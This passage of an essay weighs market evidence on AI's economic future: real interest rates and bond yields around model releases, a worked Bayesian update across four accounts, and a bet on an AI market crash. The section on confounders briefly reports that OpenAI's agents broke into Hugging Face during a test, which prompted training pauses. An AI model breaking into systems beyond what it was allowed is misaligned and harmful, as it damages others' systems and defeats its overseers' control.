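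With ρ at 1 per cent and σ at 1, growth of 1 per cent gives a real interest rate of 2 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. Economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2. Even with σ at 2, growth of 30 per cent would mean a real rate of 16 per cent.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits, but the higher interest rates that come with it make those profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction lowers share prices. Chow and his co-authors therefore use inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so the yield is a real interest rate. In the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Those periods overlap heavily, so the evidence is weaker than it looks, but survey forecasts from 89 countries show the same pattern.

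In the original forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from the low real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years that either transformative AI is unlikely in that time or markets are badly wrong. Anyone who holds the fast-transformation view has to accept that markets are badly wrong or find a fault in the argument.

One weakness of the Ramsey rule is that it treats future growth as certain. Someone buying a 30-year bond might face two possible futures: growth stays at 1 per cent, or it jumps to 30 per cent after ten years and makes her so rich that the bond's payout hardly matters to her. A 25 per cent chance of the second future therefore cuts the bond's value today by about 25 per cent. That raises the interest rate by only about one percentage point, because the loss is spread over 30 years.

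| Chance that growth jumps to 30% after ten years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 90% | about 10% |

Ordinary real interest rates are therefore hard to reconcile with investors being nearly certain of explosive growth, but they easily fit a 10 per cent chance of it.

Real rates have risen. Many estimates of the US natural rate, the real rate expected once temporary shocks have passed, are about one percentage point higher than in 2020. But AI doesn't seem to be the cause, according to *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026). The paper adds up the changes in four market-based estimates during the three-day periods around important AI releases. If optimism about AI had pushed rates up, the estimates should have risen in those periods, but they fell by a total of 0.23 to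 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise since 2020, and the rest is unexplained.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found the same pattern around 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mostly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, this would mean good news about AI made investors expect slower growth in consumption, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance.

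That would be a strange reaction, and economists have proposed several others:

- AI may enrich people who own shares and make everyone else poorer or less secure. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year while the risk-free rate falls to near zero.
- Rich households save a larger share of their income, so if AI's gains go mostly to them, they will want more safe assets.
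- Faster growth brings in more tax, which makes government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* makes this case.

The theory gives no firm prediction, and even two papers by the same economist differ. A year before the paper with near-zero rates, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) found that interest rates would rise substantially before transformative AI arrived if a household's wealth determined how much of the AI workforce it would control.

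The evidence from bond yields isn't settled either. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) confirmed that yields fell around releases of closed models, but found that they rose by roughly 0.1 points around releases of open ones. With both kinds included, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

A bubble could also raise interest rates, because companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres compete with other borrowers, whether or not the data centres ever make a profit. In May 2026 a Reuters column quoted Barclays' view that large capital spending needs, together with rising productivity, pointed to a higher neutral real rate. But expected growth could have only a small effect on rates. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) calculates how much growth would justify the technology companies' capital spending.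 In its model, expected long-term growth is about 7 per cent a year, with a lot of risk, but the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point because the risk also makes investors want safe assets.

Chow and his co-authors concede some of this. Their formula includes a term for uncertainty that lowers the rate. They also accept that growth wouldn't raise rates if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours, or if new products kept extra money as valuable as ever. Interest rates therefore deserve less weight than most rows in the table. A rise of two percentage points or more would support the fast-transformation account if neither government debt nor data-centre borrowing could explain it, but unchanged rates would be weak evidence against it.

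### A worked update

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to combine observations. She multiplies her probability for each account by how likely the observation would be if that account were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose she starts by giving each account a 25 per cent probability. AI shares then halve, but AI revenue still doubles over the next two years. The starting probabilities and likelihoods here are invented.

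| | Start | Chance that shares halve | After shares halve | Chance that revenue then doubles | After revenue doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bubble | 25% | 0.6 | 32% | 0.1 | 8% |
| Delayed impact | 25% | 0.6 | 32% | 0.5 | 39% |
| Fast transformation | 25% | 0.3 | 16% | 0.8 | 32% |
| Ordinary technology | 25% | 0.4 | 21% | 0.4 | 21% |

The halving leaves the simple bubble and delayed-impact accounts tied, and whether revenue doubles then separates them. If it failed to double, the simple bubble account would rise to 47 per cent, while delayed impact would fall to 26 per cent and fast transformation to 5 per cent.

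The ordinary-technology account ends at 21 per cent in either case. After the halving, the forecaster's overall chance that revenue will double is 0.4, the same as her figure for that account, so the result doesn't change the account's probability. Readers would certainly dispute her 0.4 for the account. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably object that AI revenue has been growing almost fivefold a year, so doubling in two years would be quite likely for an ordinary technology. If their account gets 0.7 instead, it ends at 32 per cent, just behind delayed impact at 34.

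The delayed-impact account includes a bust by definition, so its defenders might say that 0.6 is too low a probability for the halving. Using 0.9 instead would raise the account's final probability to 49 per cent. But 0.9 would have to be the chance of a bust within the forecast period, not just eventually.

The starting probabilities matter less than one might expect. Someone who starts with 50 per cent on the simple bubble and splits the rest equally among the other accounts would end with 20 per cent on it, mostly because of the 0.1 for revenue. Zitron would probably dispute the 0.1, arguing that customers can go on wasting money for two years.

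The 0.8 for the fast-transformation account has to be the chance that revenue doubles after a halving, because the chance in an ordinary year ignores any damage the crash did to funding. A forecaster who sees capex and Nvidia's sales both fall by half also has to avoid updating fully on each. Much of capex is spent on Nvidia's chips, so that would count nearly the same event twice.

As of early December 2026, only the starting column applies. Nvidia's shares nearly halved at their lowest, but AI shares as a group haven't.

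### Bets on a crash

Two members of the effective altruism community tried to settle the definition of a crash in advance. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, announced in May 2025 that Remmelt would receive $25,000 if the AI market crashed by the end of 2026 and pay $5,000 if it didn't. (Marcus is a trader and forecaster, not the AI critic Gary Marcus.) A crash meant at least two of these three things:

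- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 came in below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 came in below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

At those odds, Remmelt needed at least a one-in-six chance of winning to break even. He estimated his chance at about a quarter, which gave him an expected gain of $2,500, while Marcus estimated it at about 4 per cent. Remmelt soon lowered his estimate to one in eight, which gave him an expected loss of $1,250, but he kept to the bet.

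By spring 2026 he could no longer win. OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025, eight times its threshold, and Anthropic had taken in more than 11 times its threshold. A commenter calculated that both had probably passed their 2026 thresholds in the first two months of the year, so even a collapse at Nvidia wouldn't have let him win. Marcus agreed and asked for his money.

The bet was a fair test of whether customers would leave, but Remmelt was mainly worried about investors. He thought a crash was likely by 2029 and expected investment to collapse while subscriptions mostly held up. One reader pointed out that the bet's criteria didn't match that scenario. AI shares fell in autumn 2026, during the period of the bet, but this didn't affect it.

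The two men had discussed investment criteria and couldn't agree on any. Remmelt suggested a steep drop in venture deals. Marcus wanted to exclude falls that came from interest rates, tariffs or the wider market. They considered Anthropic's valuation, but Remmelt worried that its executives would sell shares at a lower price only if they had to, much as homeowners hold on to their houses in a downturn. They also considered the share of AI companies in the start-up programme Y Combinator, but Remmelt thought enthusiasm would fade there last.

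Remmelt gave higher probabilities when his definition was looser. When he first offered a bet, he guessed, without precise criteria, that there was a 40 per cent chance of a crash that year, and said he would lower this for a precise definition. He also has a longer-running forecast that AI investment and AI share prices will both drop by a large amount by August 2029 and stay down for at least three months. He started above 80 per cent, went above 90, dropped to 40 after the 2024 US election because he had underestimated the technology industry's influence on the government, and then rose in steps to 70. He never defined "large", so he and a critic could disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

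In the comments on the bet, two other readers arranged a smaller one on whether US unemployment would average more than 8 per cent in 2027. The result wouldn't separate the accounts well, because either rapid automation or a recession after an AI bust could push unemployment that high.

A bet on the first row of the table would be more informative, because the outcome would depend on the point where the two views disagree, not on share prices. Someone who holds the simple bubble view could bet that Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue will be below $108 billion a year at the end of 2028, and someone who expects delayed impact could take the other side.

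### What could mislead

AI companies sometimes slow down on purpose. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September, and Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

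Such pauses can make progress look slower than it would otherwise have been. A company on course to gain 28 points on Epoch's index in a year would gain only about 23 if it made no progress during a two-month pause, and would miss the table's threshold of 25 for fast transformation. Dividing the gain by the number of months of normal training adjusts for this. The adjustment is probably a bit too generous, because researchers can do other useful work during a pause.

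Shelving a model also affects revenue. OpenAI's sales were flat between September and November, when it had planned to be selling GPT-6.1 Astra. Nobody outside the company knows how much the model's absence mattered, but it is one reason not to attribute the whole shortfall to weak demand.

Shortages of chips or power can also look like a loss of interest. In the week before the November sell-off, Intel reported a 78 per cent rise in data-centre revenue, but its shares fell after a weak forecast linked to a memory shortage, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026). The price of renting an AI chip usually shows which problem a supplier has, because it rises when supply is short and falls when customers lose interest.

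Higher prices can also inflate capex figures. If companies raise spending from $800 billion to $1 trillion while equipment prices rise by 25 per cent, they get no more equipment than before. Counting chips or megawatts avoids this problem.

The effects of new laws are harder to separate from those of investors' doubts, because the two can arrive in the same week. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the S&P 500 fell 4.4 per cent, as Stanciuc reports, and a fund that tracks chip makers fell 12 per cent. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) describes heavy losses in shares tied to building data centres. Limits on construction would hurt those companies, but so would investors deciding that the industry was building too much. Comparing states over the next few years would help. If projects stop only in states with new restrictions, the law is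 the more likely cause, whereas a fall in demand should affect projects everywhere.

Revenue is the most useful early test, but it is misleading when it comes from other AI companies. For example, a start-up that sells an AI coding tool might collect $20 million from customers and $80 million from investors, then pay all $100 million to Anthropic. The two companies' sales would add up to $120 million of AI revenue, although customers outside the industry paid only $20 million. If venture funding stopped, Anthropic could lose most of the $100 million even if all the start-up's customers were happy with the product.

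The test should therefore count only money from firms and households outside the AI industry. AI companies don't publish that figure, but measuring revenue long after a crash would exclude some of the money from inside the industry. A start-up that lives on investors' money can keep paying its bills for a year or so after the funding stops, so revenue six months after a crash would still include many such payments. After two years, most of those start-ups would have failed, found paying customers or raised money again, so the table uses the end of 2028 as its test date.
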